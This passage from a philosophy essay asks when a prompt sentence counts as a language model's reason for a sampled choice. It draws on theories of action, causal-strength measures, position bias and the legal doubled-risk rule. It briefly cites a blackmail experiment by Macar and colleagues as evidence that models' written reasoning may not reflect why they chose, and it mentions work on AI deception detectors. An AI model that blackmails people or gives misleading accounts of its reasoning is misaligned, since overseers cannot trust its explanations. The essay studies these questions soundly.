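The first model meets all three conditions. The second becomes more likely to pick A whenever the prompt says anything extra about B, so it is hard to believe that it picks A because B is late. Running the prompt a million times with and without "B often delivers late" wouldn't distinguish the two models, but running the other prompts would. The probability-raising view implies that the sentence moved both models whenever they picked A, which seems wrong for the second.

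The conditions have to allow for context. If the firm would welcome late deliveries, the sentence about lateness should make A less likely. A model that still shifts towards A is responding more to the word "late" than to the firm's needs.

They also have to allow for imperfection. Schlosser holds that the causal strength of a rational agent's reasons must tend to match their normative strength as the agent sees it, but he accepts that the match may often be poor. In one of his examples, Alice judges that she should lie, but she is strongly inclined to be honest and tells the truth. The firm could look for a similar mismatch by asking the model to rank the sentences about B by importance and comparing the ranking with the probability shifts. If the model ranks lateness last but its probabilities shift sharply when the prompt mentions lateness, then lateness may still be moving the model,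 though by more than the ranking would suggest.

### What has the tendency

The tendency to pick A could belong to the model as a whole, to the output distribution, or to the single conversation in which the choice occurred.

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses a game of twenty questions to illustrate the difficulty. A human player thinks of an object at the start and then answers questions about it. A model can answer the questions without having settled on an object. When the other player gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers, and if the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. The paper compares the model to a superposition of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation continues.

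If a one-token choice of supplier works like this, there was no hidden choice of A before the draw, only a tendency for the firm to explain. The comparison fits less well for models that reason in writing. Scalena and colleagues found that such models often reach a stable answer well before the reasoning ends, and by then the text may have largely determined the final draw.

The output distribution is the least promising candidate for having reasons. It is a list of probabilities, and it doesn't choose a supplier, just as a person's probability of lying doesn't tell a lie. The model as a whole is a better candidate, since the same weights, the numbers fixed in training, produce the responses to every version of the prompt. But a provider can run one model in many conversations at once. If the model is the agent, it may pick A for one firm and B for another at the same moment, given identical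 prompts. It would also have read in some conversations that B is late and in others that B is punctual.

A single conversation has one prompt and one answer, so it is the natural thing to question about a choice. But it shows only one response, and responsiveness is a pattern across many. It may be most sensible to say that the conversation made the choice and that the model, given that prompt, had the tendency. In the human case, the same person has a settled disposition to honesty and tells the truth on a particular occasion, so philosophers of human action have had less need to separate the two roles.

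How much of the surrounding software to include also matters. In an example from Fischer, a surgeon called Black has put a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Clinton if he shows any inclination to vote for Bush. Jones decides on his own to vote for Clinton, so the device does nothing. Fischer thinks Jones is responsible for his vote because of how it actually came about.

A company could build something similar by discarding every answer of B and drawing again until the model picks A. The whole product would then pick A every time, with or without the sentence about lateness, so it would not be responsive to reasons. But in the close case, the first draw is A in 82% of runs, and in those runs the filter does nothing. It seems fair to explain those choices by the model's own tendency, as Fischer explains Jones's vote by his own deliberation. This suggests looking at the process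 that actually produced the answer and leaving out mechanisms that were never used.

### Asking for the reason for this choice

The main objection to this view is that people want reasons for particular acts. They praise and blame each other for what they did, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines accountability in terms of performing a particular action. If a model rejects a job candidate, she wants to know why it rejected her. On some of Macar and colleagues' prompts, the answers were split almost evenly. On this view, a candidate rejected in such a case would learn which considerations counted for and against her, but any reason she got for the rejection would apply equally to the runs in which the same model invited her to interview.

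Another problem for the view is Davidson's agent who has two reasons and acts on only one. In an example adapted from the philosopher Carl Ginet, a woman goes into a sleeping friend's room. She wants both to get her glasses and to wake him for company, but perhaps she goes in only for the glasses.

Ginet would locate the difference in her intention at the time, as O'Connor does. A model that writes "B delivers late, so A" before it answers could have something comparable. But critics of Ginet object that intending to act on a reason doesn't make it the reason one acts on, and Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiment gives similar grounds for caution about what models write. An explanation that the model writes after choosing A is even weaker evidence, because the model samples the explanation too, and another run from the same point might cite price.

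A defender of the view can reply that the reasons for a tendency are also the reasons for each choice that results from it. Salt dissolves in a particular glass of water because it is soluble, and explaining this doesn't require a separate kind of solubility for each glass. Likewise, if the model tends to pick A because B is late and A is cheaper, and this run ends in A, then those are also its reasons for picking A this time. There is no further reason why the draw gave A rather than B.

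This reply brings the view close to the probability-raising view, since on both views the firm can now say that lateness moved the model in this run. The two views still differ on the second model in the table, whose tendency to pick A doesn't follow the merits of the suppliers, and on what the firm's statement means. On the view that reasons explain tendencies, "the model picked A because B is late" is shorthand for a claim about how this model responds to such prompts, plus the fact that A was sampled.

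This seems right for a one-token choice, because such a choice is one of Hitchcock's probability pools, in which neither price nor lateness can be singled out as the real reason. The woman entering her friend's room is different, because something in her deliberation might settle which desire she acted on.

A model that reasons before answering is more like her, so anyone who gives this reply has to specify which tendency the choice expresses. In the first version of the reliability and cost example, the sentence about lateness made A more likely at the start of the run, but it made no difference once the model had begun to reason about cost. In runs that discussed only cost, lateness was still a reason if the choice gets its reasons from the tendency at the start, but not if it gets them from the tendency just before the answer.

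The later tendency gives the better result here, but relying on it alone would ignore whatever led the model to its line of reasoning. Some libertarians about free will face a similar choice about where in deliberation to place chance. Alfred Mele, for example, has described a view on which the beliefs that come to mind during deliberation can be undetermined, although the resulting judgment determines the decision. A defender of the tendency view could follow how the tendencies change with each draw in the text, but the account would then have much in common with the view that the reason must have worked through the actual reasoning.

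The reply is harder to defend when the draw was unlikely. In the close case, the longer guarantee more than doubled B's small chance. If the model then picks B, the choice expresses a real but minor tendency, which the guarantee helps sustain. So we can say that the model picked B for the guarantee, as long as we don't mean that the guarantee outweighed the lateness. Schlosser's Alice tells the truth against her judgment, but she has a strong inclination to do so. The model, by contrast, had a computation that favoured A by more than four to one, and the random number happened to fall in the range assigned to B.

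If nothing in the prompt favours B, a choice of B has no reason behind it. The model still has some tendency to pick B, because softmax never reduces a probability to zero, but picking it is closer to Kane's mistake with the coffee machine than to a torn decision. Whether an improbable outcome can still have an explanation is a separate question.

An odd draw shows why the pattern of responses matters. Suppose the model has a very small chance of naming D, a supplier that the prompt never mentions and that the firm can't use. Give A a logit of 0 and D a logit of −6, and suppose the sentence about lateness lowers B's logit from 0.5 to −1.5 and changes nothing else. The probability of D then more than doubles, from about 0.0009 to 0.0020, because the probability that B loses goes to the other suppliers. But it would be absurd to say that the model picked D because B is late. D's odds against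 A haven't changed, and if they also stay the same whatever the prompt says about the firm's needs, the draw isn't a response to reasons and the firm should treat it as a slip.

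## The view that a reason must be more than an influence

A language model's answer can depend on features of the prompt that are irrelevant to the question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small open model. When asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as options A to D, the model correctly answered A. The researchers then rotated the options so that A was electrical, then solar, then light, and the model answered A every time. The probability of "light" was 0.68 when it came first, but no more than about 0.01 when electrical or solar came first.

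That shift is larger than the one the sentence about lateness produces in the close case. So on the probability-raising view, coming first moved the model to pick "light". But it was hardly the model's reason, because an answer's position doesn't support that answer. Nobody calls typing errors or layout changes reasons either, though they can also shift a model's probabilities.

Order seems to matter most when a model is unsure. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), which reviews this research, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the options, and conjectured that this happens when a model is uncertain among its top two or three choices. Tamba later tested four models and could detect a position bias only where their accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. The logistic curve alone would produce some of this pattern, just as it gives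 the sentence about lateness a larger effect in the close case than in the settled one. The firm therefore has to worry about order most in close cases. Asking for written reasoning may help. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt significantly reduced position bias in almost all the models tested.

Some philosophers would conclude that a reason has to do more than change the odds. On their view, B's lateness moved the model only if the model treated it as counting against B.

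### Davidson's argument from "because"

In 1963 Donald Davidson published his argument that reasons are causes, and it opens his collected *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). He takes a reason for acting to be a pair of mental states. One is a "pro attitude", such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions of some kind, and the other is a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, someone who turns left at a fork to get to Katmandu wants to get there and believes the left turn leads there.

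Many philosophers at the time thought that such a pair explains an action just by making sense of it, with no need for causes. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. The driver knows he ought to signal and knows how, and seeing his movement as a signal makes it intelligible. Davidson objects that all of this could be true without explaining why the driver raised his arm. A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not perform it for that reason. Davidson thinks causation explains what it means to act *because* of a reason, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to offer another explanation.

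Davidson's requirement of a pro attitude rules out position as a reason for choosing a supplier, unless the model somehow values picking whatever comes first. His "because" requires B's lateness to have helped produce the choice. Since the choice is sampled, he needs an account of what it means to cause a chance outcome, and one candidate is that a cause raises the probability of its effect. On that reading, lateness can have been the reason only if it shifted probability towards A, except where a backup cause hides its effect, but such a shift is not enough to show that lateness was the reason.

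Influence isn't sufficient, partly because something can cause a belief or choice in the wrong way. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga in which someone sees Aline, drops his coffee in surprise and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. Seeing Aline helps explain this belief, but he didn't infer the stain from her presence. Similarly, adding "B often delivers late" to the prompt makes the description of B longer, and the model might favour whichever supplier has the shorter description. The sentence would then state a good reason to pick A, but it would make A more likely because of its length and not because B is often late.

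### Seeing a consideration as favouring the choice

In *Practical Reality* (2000), Jonathan Dancy argues that a motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which someone acts, not a mental state. His main argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it must be possible to act for a good reason, so whatever motivates people has to be the sort of thing that could favour an action. B's lateness could favour picking A, but a state of mind is the wrong sort of thing to favour an action.

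Dancy holds that explaining an action by its reasons is different from giving its causes. People sometimes act on false beliefs, as when someone rejects a supplier over late deliveries that never happened, and those deliveries can't have caused the choice. On this account, a probability shift is at most evidence about the model's reasons. Suppose a model writes that A is cheaper and more punctual, then picks A, and that the price difference alone would have given A the same 0.99 probability. Deleting the sentence about punctuality would leave that probability unchanged, but Dancy could still say that the model picked A in the light of both considerations.

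The difficulty is that another model might write the same words but act only on price. Davidson can say that lateness helped cause one model's choice but not the other's, even if a backup made this hard to detect. Dancy needs some other difference between the two models, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

Still, Dancy seems right that causing a choice isn't enough to make something a reason for it. The encyclopedia describes a case from Warren Quinn in which someone turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, though he sees nothing good about doing so. This person doesn't seem to be acting for a reason, and Phi-3-mini's preference for option A looks much the same.

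Boghossian defends a similar requirement for inference. His "taking condition" is that someone who infers a conclusion must take the premises to support it, and must draw the conclusion because of that. He imagines a habitual depressive whose thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, but he isn't inferring one from the other. So ruling out roundabout causes, like the length of B's description, wouldn't be enough to show that lateness was the reason, because the word "late" might simply call up unfavourable words about B.

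Boghossian limits his account to reasoning that leads to beliefs, so applying it to a choice of supplier goes beyond what he claims. He also has trouble saying what taking is. If it is a belief that the premises justify the conclusion, it seems to demand too much of children. A boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree can work out that the friend must be behind the hedge, perhaps without having the concept of justification. If taking is following a rule, working out what the rule requires seems to need a further inference, which leads to a regress.

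Others require less. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the taking condition can't explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference, and that an account of inference doesn't need it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, hold that a thinker can implicitly take premises to support a conclusion, if rules built into the mind guide the step from premises to conclusion.

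On Boghossian's stricter standard, a one-token choice of A probably doesn't count as made for a reason. His account covers conscious reasoning that a person carries out, and he leaves quick, automatic processes to a different account. A model that writes "B delivers late, so A" comes closer, because "so" presents the lateness as support. But Boghossian denies that being ready to cite a consideration makes it one's reason. That readiness can be very good evidence that it was, but the consideration must also have played a part in the reasoning at the time.

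When the answer is a single token, neither the taking condition nor the probability-raising view can distinguish one draw from another. But the taking condition can separate lateness from influences such as position.

### Tests that look at meaning

Someone who likes the probability-raising view could try to meet these objections by adding conditions on the shift:

- it stays about the same when the firm paraphrases the sentence;
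- it reverses when the meaning of the sentence reverses; and
- it fits the model's other goals, including whatever the firm has asked it to achieve.

Here is how four imaginary models would respond. All four shift towards A when they read "B often delivers late", but for different reasons. Each entry gives the direction of the shift compared with a prompt that doesn't mention B's deliveries.

| What the model responds to | "B's shipments tend to miss their dates" | "B is almost never late" | "B often delivers late", when the firm wants late delivery |
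|---|---|---|---|
| The word "late" | None | Towards A | Towards A |
| Unpleasant associations | Towards A | Towards B | Towards A |
| How delivery times affect the firm | Towards A | Towards B | Towards B |
| Which supplier the user seems to prefer | Towards A | Towards B | Towards B |

Paraphrasing the sentence or reversing it exposes the model that reacts to the word "late", but not the model that reacts to unpleasant associations. The second model responds to what the sentence means but, like the depressive, doesn't treat it as support for anything. Exposing it requires changing what the firm wants.

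The model that follows the user's apparent preference passes all three tests. It picks A because mentioning B's lateness suggests that the user prefers A. If models can have reasons, it may well have one, but its reason is the user's preference, not B's lateness. This is again Davidson's problem of two possible reasons. The firm could separate them by stating in every prompt that the buyer prefers B, then adding and removing the sentence about lateness. If the sentence still shifts the model towards A, the buyer's preference can't be the whole explanation.

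Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, give an example that suggests a further test. Someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. Even after they learn that the fish was poisoned, the smell of lutefisk still makes them feel sick, because a mere association doesn't respond to such information. The firm could likewise add that a closed bridge caused B's delays and has now reopened. If the shift towards A mostly disappears, the model is behaving more like someone who thinks past delays matter only as a guide to future ones than like the person who ate the lutefisk.

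Reversing the meaning of statements has already exposed a mistake in research on models' beliefs. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes, simple programs meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used to train them. They had apparently learned to detect something that only tended to accompany truth.

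Failing a test isn't conclusive either. Millière and Buckner point out that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable, and we don't say that they never reason. A model whose shift varies somewhat with the wording might still be responding to B's lateness.

For Boghossian, passing every test wouldn't be enough. The tests reveal dispositions, and he argues that following a rule can't consist in having dispositions, because the rule is supposed to explain why the person has them. Similarly, if a model's probabilities shift in all the right ways because it takes lateness to count against B, then taking it that way causes the shifts and can't consist in them. This is a good point about what a reason is, but the tests are still just as useful. An association with the word "late" would produce different shifts from an understanding of the problems delays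 cause, so the shifts are evidence of which one caused them.

### Whether a model can have motivating reasons

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that reasons guide a model's outputs at all. His main subject is moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent that can make commitments and whose thoughts have meaning for the agent itself. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. He thinks the same is true of language models. In his view, sampling makes a model's outputs more varied but doesn't make them choices, and written reasoning doesn't change this, because a model can generate several explanations and select the most frequent one without recognising any of them as a reason.

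Responsibility may well require more than acting for a reason does. A small child can hide behind a hedge for a reason without being morally responsible for much. Keshet's argument matters here for his claim that statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern what models do. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from a model's initial training, which rewarded predicting tokens, that it only predicts tokens. Later training rewards other things, and a training objective doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. Correlations learned in training might be how a model responds to reasons, much as the firing of neurons might be how a person does.

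Gottlieb and colleagues have a more specific argument, which allows that models might have beliefs:

1. An agent can't act for a reason without at least believing it. They think this holds whether reasons are mental states, as Davidson thought, or the facts or propositions that the agent has in mind.
2. A model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights.
3. Reading a prompt doesn't change the weights.
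4. So nothing in a prompt can become the model's motivating reason.

If this is correct, B's lateness could never be the model's reason for picking A, however closely the shift followed the meaning of the sentence. The second step is the weak one, because Davidson allows perceiving or noticing something to take the place of believing it, and people can notice something and act on it without remembering it for long. Gottlieb and colleagues also count momentary judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs.

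Experimental evidence also counts against the second step. Millière and Buckner describe Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the state of the board from the model's activations, the temporary values it computes as it processes text. When they altered the activations to change one square, the model's predicted next move changed to fit the altered board. The board differs after every move while the weights stay the same, so a model can evidently store and use information about its current situation without changing its weights. This doesn't prove that a model has beliefs, and later work suggests that Othello-GPT tracks the board with a collection of local rules. But it removes the main reason to think that a model couldn't come to believe something by reading it.

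Philosophers who ascribe beliefs and desires to AI systems often start from what those systems are disposed to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which use a language model to pursue goals, can have both beliefs and desires on almost all of the theories it considers. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, for instance, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A model that picks punctual suppliers, writes penalties for delay into contracts and orders early from slow firms would then want deliveries to arrive on time. A desire requires suitable dispositions across many circumstances, so Phi-3-mini's habit of preferring option A is not enough for one, and is less of a problem for this theory than it might seem.

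Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) start from the way people talk. As Millière and Buckner explain their view, we reliably and literally describe models as answering questions. This gives us some justification for thinking that models do answer questions, and answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined whether a single set of beliefs could account for a model's various outputs. Early models were often too incoherent, but highly capable ones were coherent enough that ascribing beliefs to them predicted their behaviour well. The study covered only one-off decisions, and it acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that models believe anything. Keshet takes this position, granting that talk of beliefs can be useful for prediction but denying that this makes the beliefs meaningful for the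 system.

A model's goals are harder to establish than its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what drives an animal, but that it is much less certain what drives a language model, if anything does. This makes it hard to check whether a shift fits the model's own goals, though the firm can more easily check whether it fits the goals in the prompt.

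A model that gives A a probability of 0.818 needn't be 82% confident that A is the better supplier, even if it has beliefs. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street (2025), whose argument Millière and Buckner also report, point out that the probability of a token is different from a degree of belief in a proposition, and that no one has a satisfactory way of getting from one to the other. Counting the answers from repeated runs doesn't solve this, because the counts depend on the temperature the user chose.

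## How large a shift counts as being moved

Suppose the firm accepts that a model can have reasons, and is satisfied that this one treats lateness as counting against B. Repeated runs have also shown how far "B often delivers late" raises the probability of A. The firm still has to decide whether a rise of that size means that the sentence moved the model. At least four thresholds seem reasonable:

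- any increase in the probability of A;
- a large increase;
- an increase that takes A from below 50% to above it; and
- an increase that puts the probability of necessity above one half, so that without the sentence the model would more likely than not have picked B.

### Arguments for and against each threshold

Counting any increase avoids having to choose a threshold. It also counts considerations that are weak individually but strong together. Suppose four considerations each add 1 to A's logit lead, taking it from −2 to 2. Together they raise p(A) from 0.119 to 0.881. Deleting any one of them lowers p(A) to 0.731, a difference of only 0.15. It would be odd to say that none of them moved the model when the four together did.

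But almost any remark could meet this threshold. Suppose the prompt also mentions that B's invoices are hard to read, and this raises p(A) from 0.818 to 0.819. The remark does count against B, but if the noise is shared between the two prompts, deleting it would change only about one in 800 choices of A. Telling the firm that the model picked A because of the invoices would be misleading.

Requiring a large increase, as Lewis does for chancy causes, excludes the invoices and may also exclude all four weak considerations. Whether it excludes the settled case depends on how we measure the increase.

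The 50% threshold avoids that problem. With two options, A passes 50% exactly when its logit overtakes B's, so the threshold identifies the considerations that changed which option the model favoured. The result is also the same at every temperature. But a rise from 49% to 51% then counts as moving the model, while a rise from 51% to 99% doesn't. It also means that if B was unlikely, the model couldn't have chosen it for a reason, such as its longer guarantee.

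The probability of necessity concerns the choice the firm actually received, which is what the firm asked about. The close case passes this test with a value of at least 0.54, and the settled case fails it under any coupling. But each of the four weak considerations also fails under any coupling, because its probability of necessity is at most 0.31.

One half is also a strange threshold for influence. It makes sense as a threshold for belief, because if there is a fact about whether the model would have picked B, the firm should believe whichever answer is more probable. But on the probability-raising view there need not be such a fact, and if there isn't, one half has no special significance.

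### Different ways to measure the shift

Fitelson and Hitchcock (2011), in *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength*, surveyed the formulas that philosophers and scientists have proposed for how strongly a cause affects its effect. The formulas don't just use different scales. They can disagree about which of two causes is stronger, as they do for the close and settled cases:

| Measure at T = 1 | Close case | Settled case |
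|---|---|---|
| Difference, p₁ − p₀ | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Ratio, p₁ / p₀ | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Odds ratio | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Cheng's causal power, (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) | 0.71 | 0.82 |

As before, p₁ is the probability of A with the sentence and p₀ is the probability without it. The odds ratio divides the odds of A against B with the sentence, p₁/(1 − p₁), by the odds without it, p₀/(1 − p₀). The psychologist Patricia Cheng's measure divides the increase in the probability of A, p₁ − p₀, by the probability of B without the sentence, 1 − p₀. If the sentence never changes a choice from A to B, Cheng's measure is the share of would-be B choices that it changes to A.

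Depending on the measure, the sentence had a larger effect in the close case, the same effect in both, or a larger effect in the settled case. Only the close case would pass a threshold of 0.3 on the difference, and only the settled case would pass a threshold of 0.75 on Cheng's measure.

Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, argues that the difference should be the default, partly because of how it handles chains of causes. If a cause affects an outcome only through one intermediate step, he thinks the strength of the whole chain should be the product of the strengths of its links, and the difference meets this condition. In the earlier example of a model that writes a line about either delivery or price, the sentence raises the chance of a line about delivery by 0.63, and a line about delivery rather than price raises the chance of A by 0.70. Multiplying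 these gives 0.44, the sentence's overall effect.

Sprenger also argues against the ratio. Suppose someone tosses a coin after each run. The chance that the model picks A and the coin lands heads is 0.409 with the sentence and 0.189 without it, so the ratio is still 2.2. By this measure, the sentence is as strong a cause of A together with heads as it is of A alone, though it has no effect on the coin. Sprenger warns that a doctor who relied on ratios could make a similar mistake by prescribing a painkiller for high cholesterol because it has a large effect on headache and cholesterol together.

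The ratio has another weakness when there are two options. In the settled case, the sentence multiplies the chance of A by only 1.3 but divides the chance of B by 5.7. The shift is the same either way, so whether it counts as large shouldn't depend on which supplier the firm mentions. The difference and the odds ratio don't have this problem.

Sprenger's arguments are persuasive if the aim is to measure how much a consideration changes what happens, which is how he defines causal strength. The odds ratio seems better for measuring how much weight the model gives the consideration. The sentence adds as much to A's lead in the settled case as in the close case, and it changes fewer choices only because the model already leaned towards A. Similarly, a buyer who cares a lot about punctuality may already prefer A for its price. But a large odds ratio can go with a negligible effect, since a ratio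 of 7.4 could also mean a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0007.

### The doubled-risk rule

Courts have had to set a threshold in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. Someone who took a drug and became ill may be able to show that the drug makes the illness more common, but civil law usually requires proof that the drug more likely than not caused this person's illness. Some US courts have therefore required evidence that exposure more than doubles the risk.

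A federal appeals court applied this rule in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, 43 F.3d 1311. The plaintiffs had been born with limb defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Such defects occur in about one in a thousand births anyway, so the court held that the plaintiffs needed to show a rate above two per thousand among mothers who took the drug. None of their epidemiologists claimed the rate was that high, and the plaintiffs lost.

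The rule follows from the lower bound on the probability of necessity. When p₁ is greater than p₀, the bound is

PN ≥ (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1/RR

where RR, the relative risk, is p₁/p₀, the same ratio as in the table. If RR is above 2, the probability of necessity must be above one half. For example, if the drug raised the rate of defects from one to three per thousand, at most one of the three would have occurred without it, so it caused at least two.

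*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) applies the bounds to Ann, who took aspirin and recovered from a headache. In a hypothetical trial, 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without it, a relative risk of 2.5. If Ann is like the people in the trial, the probability that the aspirin caused her recovery is between 0.6 and 1. The trial gives Ann all the information she needs to decide whether to take aspirin, but it can't narrow this range.

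The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have long objected to how courts use the rule. One of their objections, according to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), is that the rule doesn't work in reverse. A relative risk below 2 shows only that the lower bound is below one half, and the true value may be higher. The court in *Daubert* overlooked this when it wrote that such a figure "actually tends to disprove legal causation". *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, also stresses that the formula gives only a lower bound.

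The same shift can give different probabilities of necessity, depending on how the software samples. Suppose a consideration raises a language model's probability of choosing A over B from 0.40 to 0.60, a ratio of 1.5. The probability of necessity is the chance that the model, having chosen A, would have chosen B without the consideration. If the software uses the Gumbel-max method with the same noise in both cases, that chance is one third. If it instead uses a single random number and always lists the more probable option first, every number below 0.60 gives A with the consideration and B without it, so the chance is 1.

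Greenland and Robins's other objection is that an exposure can bring an illness forward. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the harm would have happened later or not at all. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example of how relative risk can miss this. Of two exposed people, one dies during a study and the other survives. Without the exposure, the first would have died later but still during the study, and the second would still have survived. One in two dies either way, so the relative risk is 1, even though the exposure hastened the only death.

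A choice that consists of a single token can't be made any earlier. But when a model reasons in writing, the sentence about lateness might lead it to settle on A in the third step instead of the tenth. The final probability of A could then be the same with and without the sentence, even though the sentence first led the model to A.

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual for US judges, lists further assumptions behind the rule. For instance, the plaintiff must resemble the people in the study, because a relative risk is an average. A figure of 1.5 could come from a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population and hardly any extra risk in the rest. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, replies that such objections don't shift the burden of proof. It adds that researchers who suspect a vulnerable group can study it separately, and the argument from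 relative risk then applies again. The firm avoids the problem by testing its own prompt.

Evidence about the individual can also change the result. Green and colleagues point out that if genes account for half of the ordinary cases of a disease, and tests rule them out for a particular plaintiff, a relative risk above 1.5 might be enough. A model's written reasoning can provide similar evidence. In the first version of the reliability and cost example, the sentence about lateness raised the probability of A from 0.59 to 0.77, which is far from doubling it. But it tripled the probability that the model would reason about reliability and then pick A, from 0.19 to 0.57. If the firm can see that the model did this in a particular run, the sentence passes a doubling test for that run.

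The rule is least suitable for choices that were already likely. Limb defects are so rare that a drug could multiply their rate many times. In the settled case, A had a 0.731 chance without the sentence, so even a reason that made A certain would multiply its chance by less than 1.4, which is too little to meet the rule.

### Whether a shift is large and whether it is easy to detect

Researchers who compare two versions of a prompt often report whether the difference is statistically significant. By the usual standard, it is significant if a difference at least as large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the edit had no effect. Whether a shift meets this standard depends on how many times the researchers ran the prompts as well as on how large the shift was, so significance alone doesn't establish that the shift was large enough to count as being moved.

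To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

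| Shift in p(A) | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 0.378 to 0.818 (close case) | 16 |
| 0.731 to 0.953 (settled case) | 39 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 1,560 |
| 0.818 to 0.819 (the invoices) | 2.3 million |

The formula is only approximate for samples as small as 16, and an exact test would need a few more.

A sentence's influence on the model doesn't depend on how many times anyone runs the prompt, but statistical significance does. If significance were the threshold, the remark about invoices would count as moving the model in a study with five million runs but not in one with a thousand. A large shift can also go undetected. With five runs of each version, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would miss the shift in the close case more than 80% of the time.

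Showing that a shift exceeds a particular size can take far more runs than showing that it exists. In the close case, the sentence makes A about 2.17 times as likely, just above the factor of 2 that the doubled-risk rule requires. Sixteen runs of each version would probably reveal an effect, but it would take about 2,200 of each to have the same chance of showing that the sentence more than doubles the probability of A.

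The court in *Daubert* distinguished these questions, and gave no weight to the experts' claims of a statistically significant relationship when none of them claimed that the risk had doubled. Barnes, in *Too Many Probabilities*, describes how easily lawyers can confuse them. The 5% threshold in science limits how often chance alone would produce such data, whereas the civil standard concerns whether the exposure harmed this plaintiff, so a study can easily meet the first without meeting the second. Scientific standards look much stricter only if both are read as tolerated chances of error, 5% in science and 49% in civil law.

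### Doing without a fixed threshold

Any threshold treats two almost identical shifts differently if they fall on opposite sides of it. The firm could instead ask how much the sentence moved the model. Goh (2020), in *Strevens’s Counterexample to Lewis’s “Causation as Influence”, and Degrees of Causation*, argues that people judge some events to be causes to a greater degree than others, and that Lewis's final theory of causation doesn't account for this.

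Judge Richard Posner and other legal writers have proposed something similar for damages, arguing that they should be proportional to the probability of causation. Under the doubled-risk rule, a company whose product slightly more than doubles a risk may have to compensate everyone who develops the disease, while one whose product slightly less than doubles it may pay nothing. Under proportional damages, if a drug raised the rate of a birth defect from 1 to 1.5 per thousand and never prevented one, its maker would pay a third of each claim. According to Green and colleagues, no court had adopted such a rule for toxic substances by 2011.

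A graded answer seems right for a one-token choice, where several considerations add to the same lead before a single draw. But it requires a measure, and measuring how much difference a consideration made can miss what actually produced the choice, which is the problem of backup causes again. In Sprenger's example, an assassin poisons a king whom a second assassin would otherwise have shot, so the poison kills him but makes almost no difference to his chance of dying. Sprenger accepts that there are other senses of causal strength and defends the difference only as a measure of what would change if someone intervened. A model could reason its way to A entirely from B's lateness when it would otherwise have reached A on price, and in the same way it would be wrong to say that lateness moved it only slightly.

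The threshold could also depend on why someone is asking. Suppose that mentioning a career break lowers a job candidate's chance of an interview from 0.50 to 0.45. Over 10,000 such applications, that would mean about 500 fewer interviews, enough to justify fixing the system. But the chance of rejection rises only from 0.50 to 0.55, so under shared noise the career break made the difference in just 9% of these rejections. It seems reasonable for the employer to say that career breaks move the model, and for a court hearing a rejected candidate's lawsuit to find, on these figures alone, that she would probably have been rejected even if she hadn't mentioned the break.

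The two probabilities are the same whoever asks about them, and only whether the shift between them counts as large enough depends on the purpose. Similarly, whether a person of a given height counts as tall depends on whether they are trying out for a basketball team. The firm can give this reply to the worry that whether a sentence moved a model shouldn't depend on whether somebody later sues. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, questions the assumption behind that worry, that there is always an objective fact about whether one event caused another, but the firm doesn't have to go that far.

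If the firm has to report a single finding, it would do better to give both probabilities, 0.378 and 0.818, than to say whether the sentence moved the model. Readers can calculate the difference, the ratio, the odds ratio and the bounds on the probability of necessity from these, then apply whatever threshold suits their purpose.

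## How sampling temperature changes the verdict

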